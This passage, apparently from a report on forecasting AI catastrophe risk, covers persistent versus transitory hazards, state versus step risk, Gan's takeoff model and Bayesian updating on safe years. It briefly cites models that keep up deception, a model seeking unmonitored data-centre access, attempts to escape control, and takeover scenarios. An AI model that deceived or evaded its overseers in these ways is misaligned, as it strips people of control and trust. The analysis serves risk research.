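$$r_t = \eta + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t = \rho\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

$\eta$ is unknown but stays the same every year. Each year also has a new shock $\xi_t$, and $\rho$ is the share of last year's departure from the permanent rate that remains this year. The transitory part is entirely new each year if $\rho$ is 0, but a departure can last for decades if $\rho$ is close to 1.

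Two centuries of US interest rates gave a persistence estimate of 0.98, at which a departure from the average rate takes about 34 years to halve. But the data did not show whether departures fade slowly or never fade. Uncertainty about the rate makes a payment due in 400 years worth over 40,000 times as much as conventional discounting implies if departures never fade, and 130 times as much if they fade slowly. AI risk has no comparable record, so forecasters have to judge its persistence from what causes the risk.

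### Which causes of AI risk last

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) attributes uncertainty about existential risk from AI mostly to ignorance rather than randomness. Lohn's example is a die with three hidden sides and three visible ones, of which one has a star and two are blank. One reasonable estimate of the chance of rolling a star is one in three, the share of visible sides with a star. Suppose each hidden side also has a one-in-three chance of carrying a star. The chance of ten rolls without a star is 5.6 percent if the hidden sides stay the same, but 1.7 percent if someone replaces them at random before every roll. The player is equally ignorant in both cases, so ignorance alone doesn't make an uncertainty last.

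The unknown most likely to stay the same from year to year is the difficulty of alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes the AI company Anthropic as saying that the difficulty of developing safe advanced AI could lie anywhere from "very easy to impossible". If the difficulty depends on how machine learning works, it will be the same in 2060 as it is now.

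Switching to a different safety technique might not reduce the hazard much either, because the new technique may have the same weaknesses as the old one. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques could fail under many of the same conditions.

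But alignment might be easy for one generation of AI and hard for the next. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that decisive evidence about the difficulty can't exist until sufficiently capable systems do, and that researchers expect most current techniques to work only over a limited range of capabilities. Gan models both possibilities. The productivity of safety research is a single unknown number that affects every month, but in one variant, half the knowledge gained on early systems is useless by the time the most capable ones arrive. It seems reasonable to treat alignment difficulty as lasting while developers keep building AI in broadly the same way, and as partly new if their methods change.

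It is harder to say how much of the uncertainty about institutions and competition lasts. Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech, a research group, says that competition gives laboratories and governments little incentive to slow down or invest enough in safety (quoted in University of Queensland, 2026). That lack of incentive would outlast any particular government or chief executive. Dung and Mai also count unwillingness to give up money or performance for safety among the weaknesses that techniques may share.

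But the competitors' positions can change quickly. Lifland and colleagues estimate that the United States leads China in AI capabilities by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted. They expect domestic regulation to help only for a limited time, while an international agreement could provide years or even decades of extra time. Policy can change faster still. In an expert survey that closed on June 10, 2026, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models, though these had already been released. The middle rows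 of the table probably match institutions and competition most closely.

Single incidents are the strongest candidate for uncertainty that is new each year. Lifland and colleagues want companies to have plans for a training run that produces a more capable model than expected, and for catching a model that is trying to get unmonitored access to a data centre. Whether staff catch one such attempt depends partly on luck that won't carry over to the next. But a company with weak monitoring will miss many attempts, so the rate of dangerous incidents can persist even if their timing and outcomes vary. Lohn cites evidence that models keep up a deception 85 percent of the time, apparently at random, while experts still don't know when a model would start to deceive. A forecaster can average out the luck within each year but should carry uncertainty about the underlying rate from one year to the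 next.

### Reading a published forecast

A single yearly figure doesn't reveal how much of the forecaster's uncertainty lasts. A risk of 2 percent for next year is consistent with every row of the table above. Forecasts for two or more dates are more informative because they imply a hazard for each period between the dates. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the probabilities of catastrophe by dates $t_1$ and $t_2$, the average yearly hazard between the dates is

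$$\frac{1}{t_2-t_1}\ln\frac{1-F_1}{1-F_2}$$

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people then alive die within five years. The experts answered for three dates and two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The table gives the median answers and the hazards they imply, counting from mid-2026 to the end of each year named.

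| | Rapid: probability by end date | Rapid: yearly hazard | Slow: probability by end date | Slow: yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 1% | 0.22% | 0.08% | 0.018% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 5% | 0.21% | 1% | 0.046% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 10% | 0.11% | 2% | 0.020% |

In the rapid scenario, the implied hazard stays level until 2050 and then halves. Lasting uncertainty could produce this pattern. If there is a 13 percent chance that the hazard is 2 percent every year and an 87 percent chance that it is zero, the probability of catastrophe is 1.1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. These figures almost exactly match the experts' medians.

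The same figures would fit experts who are sure what the hazard is and expect it to fall around the middle of the century. The chance of avoiding the catastrophe until 2500 is 87 percent with the 13 percent chance of a lasting hazard, but 58 percent if the hazard is known and stays at 0.11 percent a year after 2100. Forecasts for a few dates therefore narrow down the possibilities but can't distinguish lasting uncertainty from an expected fall in the risk.

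*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) faces the same ambiguity when it estimates a yearly risk from forecasts of major pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100. It gives the example of a forecaster who thinks a pandemic is certain every year under present conditions and impossible once they end, and that they have a 90 percent chance of ending each year. Anyone who attributed this forecaster's long-run probability to a small constant risk would badly underestimate the danger under present conditions.

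In the slow scenario, the implied hazard more than doubles after 2030. Uncertainty about a constant hazard can't cause this rise, because each safe year makes the high hazards less likely, so the experts must expect the danger itself to grow. There is also some evidence of persistence. The hazard after 2050 is about five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, so the experts expect the speed of progress before 2030 to affect the risk for the rest of the century.

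These hazards are approximate because the experts' medians are round numbers. If the true figure for 2030 in the rapid scenario were 0.5 percent instead of 1 percent, the first hazard would halve. Combining several experts' views can also change the pattern. The figures are not estimates of existential risk, because a catastrophe that kills 10 percent of humanity would not necessarily be terminal.

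### A cap on monthly risk

Lifland and colleagues convert in the other direction, from a total risk to a monthly one. In their worked example, regulation based on outside risk assessments cuts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover from 75 percent at full speed to about 40 percent. With three leading companies, they equate that 40 percent to an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month for each company.

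If each company's risk is known to be 1 percent every month, the total risk reaches 40 percent after about 51 company-months, since $0.99^{51}$ is about 0.6. That is 17 months for each of the three companies, close to the 18 months of the group's full-speed takeoff. Regulation would probably lengthen the takeoff. If it lasted 30 months, the longest that Gan's deadline allows, there would be 90 company-months, and each company's monthly risk would have to average 0.57 percent to keep the total at 40 percent.

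Now suppose that the monthly hazard is either 0.1 or 1.9 percent, with equal probability, and is the same for every company and every month. The average is still 1 percent. Over 51 company-months, the total risk is 5 percent if the hazard is low and 62 percent if it is high, or 34 percent on average. If each company instead had its own unknown hazard, independent of the others', the total would be 38 percent. Dung and Mai's evidence that alignment techniques share weaknesses suggests that rival companies' safeguards could fail for the same reasons, which makes a common hazard more plausible.

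The total risk can exceed 34 percent even with a cap of 1 percent a month. In the example, the expected hazard starts at 1 percent and falls to about 0.6 percent after 51 safe company-months. If companies respond by developing AI faster until their expected hazard is back at the cap, the total returns to about 40 percent, because the chance of getting through each further company-month safely stays at 99 percent.

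Lifland and colleagues propose measuring risk by a weighted average of several assessors' estimates, which could also hide the difference between the two cases. An average of 1 percent could come from assessors who all estimate 1 percent, or from assessors split evenly between 0.1 and 1.9 percent. A regulator could learn more by asking each assessor for the risk over the whole takeoff as well as over the next month.

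A stricter cap would apply to the worst case the regulator can't rule out, which is how Gan defines a guarantee. If the 1.9 percent hazard had to fall to 1 percent, and the same measures reduced the 0.1 percent hazard in proportion, the total risk over 51 company-months would be 21 percent, and 40 percent in the worst case.

Whether companies could meet such a cap depends on the same lasting unknown. Gan sets the cap at about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. This is above 1 percent partly because the danger is concentrated late in the takeoff. Without safety research, the hazard from the most capable model would be about 57 times the combined cap, so research has to halve the hazard nearly six times. At the assumed productivity, each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety, so reaching the cap takes at least 17.2 of the 30 months before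 the deadline. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no plan can meet both the cap and the deadline.

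## Telling risk per year from risk per transition

A monthly cap suits a danger that builds up with time, but some of the danger from AI may instead come from each advance in capability, however many months the advance takes. State risk builds up with time spent in a dangerous situation, while transition risk, also called step risk, comes with passing from one situation to another. Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Toby Ord took it up in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk.

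Asteroids pose a state risk. Unless people learn to deflect them, the chance that one of a given size hits Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029. The EA Forum's reference entry *State vs. step risk* uses this example and gives AI as perhaps the clearest case of a step risk. According to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022), existential risk would jump soon after developers created the first superintelligent AI and would then probably stop growing, because by then either the catastrophe would have happened or the AI could prevent later ones.

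### A risk that comes only once

Ord estimates a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe within the next century, mostly from AI. Suppose, to simplify, that all of this risk comes from a single transition to advanced AI. The chance of survival is then 5/6, or 83 percent, at every date after the transition. Compounding 1 in 6 as if it were the risk of every century would wrongly give a 16 percent chance of surviving ten centuries and about a 1 in 83 million chance of surviving 10,000 years.

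Some state risk would probably remain after the passage. If the passage has risk $q$ and each of the following years has a known hazard $s$, the chance of surviving the passage and $n$ more years is

$$S_n = (1-q)(1-s)^n$$

With $q$ at 1 in 6 and $s$ at 0.01 percent, the chance of surviving the passage and 1,000 more years is 75 percent, and it falls to 31 percent for 10,000 more years. The chance would fall much more slowly if only natural risks remained. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the yearly risk to humanity's existence from natural catastrophes is below 1 in 870,000. At that rate, the chance of surviving the passage and 10,000 more years is 82 percent.

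A transition risk can look like a yearly risk if nobody knows when the transition will come. Suppose the transition has a 5 percent chance of starting each year if it has not started already, and a 1 in 6 chance of ending in catastrophe. The risk for the first year is 5 percent of 1/6, or 0.83 percent. Compounding that figure over a century gives a 43 percent chance of survival, but the true chance is 83 percent because the transition can happen only once. As estimated today, the yearly hazard falls to about 0.08 percent after fifty years because the transition is probably over by then. This is another possible reason the hazard implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's rapid scenario halves after 2050.

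The distinction also affects whether delaying advanced AI is worthwhile. Delay gives researchers more time to make AI safe, but other state risks accumulate in the meantime. If those risks come to 0.1 percent a year, a ten-year delay multiplies the chance of survival by about 0.99. To make up for that, the extra time must lower the risk of the transition from 16.7 percent to below 15.8 percent. According to *Superintelligence 27*, an online discussion of the book, Bostrom thinks the state risks of waiting for AI are low relative to the step risk, which is largely why Bostrom considers fast progress in computer hardware undesirable.

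### How the speed of progress enters

Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the distinction into an economic model, in which a single number, $A$, describes the level of technology. For pure state risk, the hazard is a function $\delta(A)$ of that level alone. The cumulative hazard therefore depends on how long humanity spends at each level. If $\dot{A}$ is the speed of progress, a unit of progress takes $1/\dot{A}$ years, so

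$$H = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{\dot{A}}\,dA$$

Developing a range of technology twice as fast halves the total hazard from that range, because the dangerous period is shorter, even though the yearly hazard may rise sooner. In one simulation, the hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 percent. Skipping ten years of development raises that chance by 0.7 percentage points.

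This result assumes that every relevant technology speeds up equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give an example in which dangerous technology speeds up while safeguards improve at their old pace. In that example, the acceleration can reduce the chance of long-run survival from a positive number to zero.

For transition risk, the hazard depends on the speed of progress as well. Leaving out safety policy, they write it as

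$$\delta_t = \bar{\delta}\,A_t^{\alpha}\,\dot{A}_t^{\zeta}$$

The constant $\bar{\delta}$ sets the overall scale, $\alpha$ determines whether more advanced technologies are more dangerous, and $\zeta$ determines how strongly the hazard responds to speed. Adding the hazard up over levels of technology instead of years gives

$$H = \int \bar{\delta}\,A^{\alpha}\,\dot{A}^{\,\zeta-1}\,dA$$

At $\zeta = 1$, speed has no effect on the cumulative hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner associate this case with a "Russian roulette" model by the economist Charles Jones, in which each new technology is like a pull of the trigger. The danger depends on the number of pulls and the risk of each, so waiting longer between them makes no difference. At $\zeta = 2$, doubling the speed doubles the cumulative hazard. This might happen if developers ran so many experiments at once that nobody could check them properly.

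A permanent stop avoids every later transition, while a slowdown with $\zeta = 1$ only postpones them. But if existing technology carries some state risk, a permanent stop leaves that risk in place forever, and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically positive. The reason, according to a passage reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), is that any state risk keeps the safest rate above zero, though that rate may be finite if $\zeta$ is above 1, because very fast growth then adds to the danger.

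Safety policy can make faster progress safer even when the risk comes from transitions. For example, monitoring wastewater for new diseases reduces the danger from several biological experiments at once, so it costs less per experiment when they run at the same time. Protective equipment doesn't get cheaper this way, because every laboratory needs its own.

### Ten generations of models

Developers are making the transition to advanced AI in steps, training one generation of models after another. Suppose ten generations remain, and a forecaster today gives each of them, taken by itself, a 5 percent chance of being catastrophically unsafe. If the ten risks are independent, the chance of getting through all of them is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 percent. If one shared fact decides them all, such as whether the standard alignment method works, the chance is 95 percent. A bad method would cause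 a catastrophe in the first generation, so getting through that one would mean the other nine are safe too.

Partial links give results between these extremes:

| What the ten generations share | Chance of getting through all ten |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% |
| The same unknown risk, equally likely to be 1% or 9% per generation | 65% |
| A 3% chance that the method fails for all of them, with a separate risk of about 2% for each | 79% |
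| Everything | 95% |

Dung and Mai found that alignment techniques could fail under many of the same conditions. This is a reason to expect some link, but it doesn't show that the link is strong enough for the last row.

The 5 percent must also be today's estimate for each generation, made before anyone sees how the earlier ones turn out. If the forecaster would instead give each of the ten generations a 5 percent risk even after all the earlier ones had been safe, perhaps because each brings new dangers, then the chance of surviving all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, whatever the generations have in common.

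A yearly figure for this kind of risk depends on how quickly developers release new generations. If each generation carries an independent 5 percent risk, the yearly risk is about 2.5 percent with one generation every two years and about 9.8 percent with two generations a year. The chance of getting through all ten generations is about 60 percent at either pace. Two forecasters can agree on the risk per generation and still disagree about the yearly risk.

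### Gan's model of a takeoff

Gan combines state hazard, step hazard and safety research in a model of the takeoff. Capability, $F$, rises from 0, when AI fully automates software engineering, to 1, when it outdoes top experts. The hazard per month is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\right]e^{-S}$$

The first term in the brackets, $h(F)$, is the state hazard of operating a model with capability $F$ for a month. A model can act against its developers' intentions, and it has more chances to do so the longer it is in use. The second term is the step hazard, which arises because nobody knows a stronger model's properties before training it. It multiplies $k(F)$, the hazard per unit of capability gained, by the monthly gain in capability, $\dot{F}$, to give a hazard per month. As in the Russian roulette case, doubling the speed of progress doubles the monthly step hazard but halves the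 number of months needed to reach a given capability, so the total step hazard is unchanged.

The last factor is the protection from safety knowledge, $S$. Adding 0.69 to $S$ halves both kinds of hazard. Knowledge grows at the rate

$$\dot{S} = a\,\bar{\sigma}(F)\,y(s)$$

where $s$ is the share of computing power that goes to safety research. The function $y(s)$ describes how much faster researchers learn as that share rises. In Gan's scenario, raising the share from 5 percent to 100 percent makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. The function $\bar{\sigma}(F)$ describes how research opportunities change as models improve. The remaining factor, $a$, is the productivity of safety research, which nobody knows. It is the same number throughout, so if it is low, researchers enter every later month with less protection than they expected.

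Slowing down therefore has two opposite effects. Researchers have more time to learn before each level of capability, but people are also exposed to each model for longer. The first effect vanishes if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a rule Gan considers, which reserves computing power for customers and safety, raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points by extending the takeoff from 18 to 30 months. But if research is as productive as the scenario assumes, Gan finds in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that a common limit on three racing laboratories would extend the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk from 75 to 4.1 percent.

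A pause stops the step hazard but not the state hazard, so its timing matters. Early models have little state hazard, so waiting with them adds little risk, and almost all the danger is still ahead, where research done during the pause can reduce it. In Gan's simplest comparison, with safety research at its usual rate, a pause doesn't reduce risk if it begins after about month 16. By then the model in use is itself very dangerous, and little hazard remains that new knowledge could reduce.

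### The numbers in the scenario

Gan fits the model to the AI Futures Project's judgments, including the 75 percent risk at full speed. Gan assumes that half of the full-speed hazard comes from states and half from steps, and that three-quarters of the total comes in the upper half of the capability range, which developers cross in the last three months. By Gan's formulas, the risk is about 15 percent over the first twelve months and, for a world that gets through those, about 71 percent over the last six. Assuming that the first-year rate continues would therefore miss most of the danger.

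The policy with the lowest reported risk is to learn first. For a year, the laboratory keeps capability at its starting level and puts all its computing power into safety research. Its total computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat the full-speed path using an eighth of its computing power for capability research, instead of half, and the rest for safety. The risk is 2 percent at the fitted productivity and 8 percent at the productivity bound, which is 69 percent of the fitted productivity and the lowest value at which the policy stays under Gan's monthly cap. Under this policy, customers receive no services for 30 months.

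These results come from a calibrated scenario and depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments and Gan's assumptions. Other forecasters start from much lower figures. Gan cites an estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety of a 25 percent chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan tests a less drastic policy that moves computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily in the early months. It cuts the risk from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the full-speed risk is lower. In both cases, the cumulative hazard falls by roughly half.

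Uncertainty about the productivity of safety research can make survival less likely, which may seem to contradict the general rule about unknown hazards. Gan fits the model so that a year's pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share, lowers the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Suppose instead that productivity is equally likely to be zero or twice the fitted value, and that the full-speed risk is 75 percent either way. With the pause, the risk is 76 percent if research is useless and 17 percent if it is doubly productive. The average is 46 percent, compared with 40 percent when productivity is known to equal the fitted value.

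The rule still holds, because it compares cases with the same expected hazard. Here the expected cumulative hazard after the pause rises from 0.51 to 0.80, because each extra unit of knowledge removes less hazard than the one before. A known cumulative hazard of 0.80 would mean a 55 percent risk of catastrophe. Uncertainty about the productivity raises the expected hazard, but because that uncertainty lasts, it also offsets part of the effect on risk.

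### What halving the hazard buys

Gan reads the 75 percent risk as a known cumulative hazard, so halving the hazard lowers the risk to 50 percent. This reading treats all the risk as chance, so even someone who knew exactly how hard alignment is would still give a 75 percent probability of catastrophe.

A forecaster's 75 percent chance of catastrophe usually already averages over the forecaster's uncertainty. For example, the forecaster might see a three-in-four chance that current alignment methods are bound to fail and a one-in-four chance that they are bound to work. Halving the hazard in the first case would then barely lower the 75 percent, because half of an enormous hazard still makes catastrophe almost certain.

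The table compares three interpretations of the same 75 percent. In the middle row, the forecaster has an exponential prior over the cumulative hazard, so the chance of survival is 1/(1 + mean cumulative hazard). In the last row, a cumulative hazard of 10 represents near-certain failure.

| What the 75% means | Hazard halved | Hazard cut to a quarter | Hazard cut to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known cumulative hazard of 1.386 | 50% | 29% | 13% |
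| An exponential prior with a mean of 3 | 60% | 43% | 23% |
| A three-in-four chance of a cumulative hazard of 10, otherwise none | 74% | 69% | 47% |

A small proportional cut, $x$, in every possible hazard raises the chance of survival by about

$$x\,E\left[He^{-H}\right]$$

The quantity $He^{-H}$ is largest when $H$ is 1, which corresponds to a 63 percent risk, and is close to zero when $H$ is very small or very large. A 1 percent cut in the hazard therefore adds most to the chance of survival in worlds where survival and catastrophe are both fairly likely. It adds 0.35 percentage points in the first row and 0.19 in the second, but only 0.0003 in the third.

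The reading also changes what a forecaster's views imply about safety measures. The AI Futures Project expects its regulation to lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. To do that, the regulation must remove 63 percent of the hazard on the first reading, 78 percent on the second and 92 percent on the third. Gan uses the first reading to fit the productivity of safety research, so a different reading would give a different estimate.

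Gan's 8 percent depends on the same choice. It corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.083, about 6 percent of the full-speed benchmark. The same proportional cut in hazard would leave a risk of 15 percent on the second reading and 34 percent on the third.

Other measures become more valuable when the risk comes mostly from ignorance. Suppose a reliable test could show before the takeoff whether the alignment method was bound to fail, and that developers would stop if it was. On the third reading, this would remove nearly all of the risk. On the first, the test would provide no new information, because every world has the same cumulative hazard. Switching to a different method also helps if it works in some of the worlds where the old one fails. If it worked in a tenth of those worlds, the total risk would fall from 75 to 67.5 percent, a far larger reduction than from halving the hazard in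 all of them.

### Which reading suits AI

Disagreement among experts is a reason to treat much of the risk as ignorance of the true hazard. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe that run from zero to almost 100 percent. People who knew the true hazard would not differ so much. Some experts also describe the outcome as nearly settled by facts about the technology. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Adler reviews under the same title, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a superintelligence built with methods like today's to kill everyone. On their view, survival depends on not building the system, and making each month somewhat safer would hardly help.

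According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, many people who expect superintelligence believe that humanity will permanently lose power if developers fail at alignment, and that AI will solve the remaining problems if they succeed. Someone who holds this view but is unsure whether alignment will succeed has a forecast much like the one in the third row of the table.

The argument that the outcome depends on chance starts from the many separate ways a takeoff could go wrong. In Gan's model, each month with a dangerous AI model adds a hazard, and so does each advance to a stronger one. Luck also matters, for example in whether staff catch an attempt to escape control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also rejects the all-or-nothing view and argues that people should prepare for challenges beyond alignment. If several challenges each carry a moderate risk, no single hidden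 fact determines the total risk, and halving the hazards can help a great deal.

If regulation can lower the risk from 75 percent to 40 percent, as the AI Futures Project's figures suggest, then at most 40 of the 75 percentage points can come from worlds that are lost whatever regulators do. If 20 points are of that kind and the other worlds share one known hazard, halving that hazard lowers the total risk to 55 percent. With 40 such points, it lowers the total to 61 percent. The first result is close to the 50 percent in the first row of the table, and the second is about midway between the first row and the last. In both cases, the reduction would be smaller if many of the other worlds had a very large hazard that only drastic measures could overcome.

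A mixture therefore seems more plausible for AI than either extreme. The difficulty of alignment is probably a lasting unknown, but accidents and human decisions would still involve chance even if that difficulty were known. Averaging experts' forecasts hides this mixture. If half of a panel gives a 50 percent risk and the other half is certain of catastrophe, the average is 75 percent. Halving the hazard lowers the first group's figure to 29 percent and leaves the second group's at 100 percent, so the average falls to 65 percent. If the whole panel had agreed on a known hazard that gave a 75 percent risk, halving it would have lowered the risk to 50 percent. Asking each forecaster for the risk with and without a specific safety measure would help to distinguish these panels.

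## Updating on years that pass safely

Suppose a year passes without an AI catastrophe and the underlying hazard does not change. In case A, the forecaster knows the hazard, so they learn nothing from the safe year and next year's risk is still 2 percent. In case B, a safe year was slightly more likely if the hazard is 0.1 percent than if it is 3.9 percent, so the forecaster should now expect a little less risk next year, even though the actual hazard is the same.

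This reasoning assumes that next year's AI systems pose the same risk as this year's. It also assumes that a safe year counts as evidence, even though a catastrophe might leave nobody to observe it.

### A century of evidence in case B

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. The posterior probability of a hazard is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the chance that it would have let $n$ years pass safely:

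$$w_i(n) = \frac{w_i(1-p_i)^n}{w_1(1-p_1)^n + w_2(1-p_2)^n + \cdots}$$

The denominator is the chance of surviving $n$ years, $S_n$. With two hazards, odds are easier to work with. In case B the odds start even, and each safe year multiplies the odds in favour of the low hazard by 0.999/0.961, or about 1.04. A hundred safe years multiply them by about 48, which gives the low hazard a probability of 98 percent.

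| Safe years so far | Probability that the hazard is 0.1% | Expected hazard next year | Chance of surviving the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.00% | 46% |
| 10 | 60% | 1.64% | 55% |
| 25 | 73% | 1.14% | 66% |
| 50 | 87% | 0.58% | 79% |
| 100 | 98% | 0.18% | 89% |

In case A, the last two columns would read 2 percent and 13 percent in every row.

The table also shows why survival is more likely in case B. Multiplying the yearly survival chances gives the right answer if the forecaster updates the hazard before each multiplication. The factor is 0.98 for the first year, 0.9804 for the second, and more than 0.998 for the hundredth. The product of all hundred factors is 46 percent, the same as the average of the two survival chances. The usual calculation is wrong because it keeps using the first year's figure for later years, which people will reach only if all the earlier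 ones were safe.

In case B, a few safe years are only weak evidence that the hazard is low. Five safe years lower the expected hazard only from 2 to 1.82 percent, because even at the high hazard, five safe years in a row are the most likely result. Safe years lower the expected hazard faster when the high hazard is larger. With a 90 percent chance of a 0.1 percent hazard and a 10 percent chance of a 19.1 percent hazard, the expected hazard also starts at 2 percent, but ten safe years cut it to 0.35 percent.

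### Laplace's rule of succession

For a beta prior with parameters $a$ and $b$, a safe year adds 1 to $b$ and leaves $a$ alone. The expected hazard after $n$ safe years is therefore

$$\frac{a}{a+b+n}$$

With $a=1$ and $b=49$, the expected hazard starts at 2 percent and falls to 1 percent after 50 safe years and 0.67 percent after 100. With $a=10$ and $b=490$, it also starts at 2 percent but falls only to 1.67 percent after 100 safe years. The sum $a+b$ acts like a number of years already observed, and the expected hazard halves only once that many more safe years have passed.

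If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, every hazard between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, and the formula becomes $1/(n+2)$. This is Laplace's rule of succession. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) describes the urn that Laplace used to derive it. The urn holds an unknown mixture of black and white balls, and someone draws one ball at a time, putting each back before drawing the next. After $n$ white balls in a row, the chance that the next is black is 1 in $n+2$. The run of white balls has about an even chance of lasting another $n$ draws.

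For AI catastrophe, the rule gives a 50 percent risk in the first year, which hardly anyone believes. The risk falls to 2 percent after 48 safe years, so a forecaster with $a=1$ and $b=49$ holds the same beliefs as someone who started from the uniform prior and then saw 48 safe years. The result also depends on when the count begins. After four safe years, the risk for the next year is 1 in 6, and after seventy it is 1 in 72. Choosing the starting year requires a separate judgment about which past AI systems could have caused a catastrophe.

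### Why the estimate falls when the hazard does not

The expected hazard falls at a rate equal to the variance that remains in the forecaster's beliefs. The proof is shortest in continuous time. Let $\lambda$ be the unknown hazard rate and $w(\lambda)$ its prior density. After $t$ safe years, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the expected hazard is

$$\bar\lambda(t) = \frac{\int \lambda\, w(\lambda)\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda}{\int w(\lambda)\, e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda}$$

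Differentiating with respect to $t$ brings down a factor of $-\lambda$ inside each integral. By the quotient rule,

$$\frac{d\bar\lambda}{dt} = -E_t[\lambda^2] + \left(E_t[\lambda]\right)^2 = -\mathrm{Var}_t(\lambda)$$

where $E_t$ and $\mathrm{Var}_t$ are the mean and variance of the posterior after $t$ safe years. Each possible $\lambda$ is a constant throughout the calculation, and only the weights on them move.

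With yearly steps, one safe year lowers the expected hazard by $v/(1-m)$, where $m$ is the mean and $v$ is the variance, so the drop is slightly more than the variance. In case B, $v$ starts at 0.000361, and the first safe year lowers the expected hazard from 2 to 1.963 percent. After a safe century, the variance is less than a tenth of its starting value, so further safe years change the expected hazard little.

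A variance is never negative, so a safe year can't raise the expected hazard, and it leaves the expected hazard unchanged only if the forecaster already knew the true hazard. Barlow (1985), in *A Bayes Explanation of an Apparent Failure Rate Paradox*, made this point about machine parts with a constant but unknown failure rate. Whatever the prior, the predicted rate falls as a part keeps working. Rodrigues and Wechsler (1993), in *A discrete Bayes explanation of a failure-rate paradox*, gave a simpler version with separate time steps, the one that fits yearly hazards.

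The estimated hazard does not always fall fastest at the start. If a forecaster begins with 90 percent probability on the 3.9 percent hazard and 10 percent on the 0.1 percent hazard, the distribution has less variance than in case B, so the estimate falls slowly at first. It falls fastest after about 57 safe years, when the two hazards have become equally likely.

### Mixed fleets and mixed patients

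Engineers first encountered this falling estimate in data on equipment failures. Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, first published in 1963, examined air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jet airliners. Each aircraft had a constant failure rate, but the rates differed between aircraft. In the pooled data, the failure rate seemed to fall with time because the systems that had run longest without failing came mostly from the aircraft with low rates.

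Proschan could check the explanation because each aircraft had its own record of failures. Humanity is a single case with no failures, so the counterpart of the fleet is the set of worlds that a forecaster considers possible. Ord shows that the expected hazard falls in the same way for a population whose members have different constant hazards and for a single object whose constant hazard is unknown. He notes that in the second case the object's hazard stays the same and only the observer's estimate of it changes.

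The Lindy effect in Ord's title is the tendency of some things to have a longer future the longer they have already lasted. Ord finds that uncertainty about the hazard rate is enough to produce this effect, even without the growing robustness that people often use to explain it. If the hazard rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, then after something has survived for a long time $t$, its expected hazard rate is close to $1/t$, whatever the maximum was.

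Ord's result even covers some hazards that rise. Suppose the hazard grows in proportion to time, but at an unknown rate. After a long safe period of $t$ years, the expected hazard is about $2/t$, so it still falls. Each year is more dangerous than the last, but the safe years are evidence that the hazard grows slowly, and this evidence eventually outweighs the yearly increase. If the hazard grows exponentially, the evidence does not outweigh the increase.

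Ord uses human ageing to show how other evidence can outweigh the effect. Life tables record the deaths of millions of people, so one person surviving another year adds almost no evidence about how mortality rises with age. Someone who turns 86 therefore has good reason to expect a higher risk of death than at 85. We have no comparable data on civilisations that build advanced AI.

The sorting of survivors can also make a safety measure look less effective than it is. *How to interpret hazard ratios* (2026) describes a medical trial in which half the patients have a hazard of 0.1 and half a hazard of 0.5, and a treatment halves both. At the start, the treated group's average hazard is half the untreated group's. After five units of time, the treatment still halves every patient's hazard, but the treated group's average is 70 percent of the untreated group's because more of its high-risk patients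 have survived.

In case B, a safety measure can leave the expected hazard after a safe century higher than it would have been without the measure. Suppose the measure halves both possible hazards, to 0.05 and 1.95 percent. The chance of surviving a century rises from 46 to 55 percent, but the expected hazard after a safe century is 0.29 percent with the measure and 0.18 percent without it. This happens because the measure makes the higher hazard easier to survive, so a safe century is weaker evidence that the hazard is low. People comparing the two worlds a hundred years from now could wrongly conclude that the measure had increased the risk.

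### Do AI agents become more reliable during a task?

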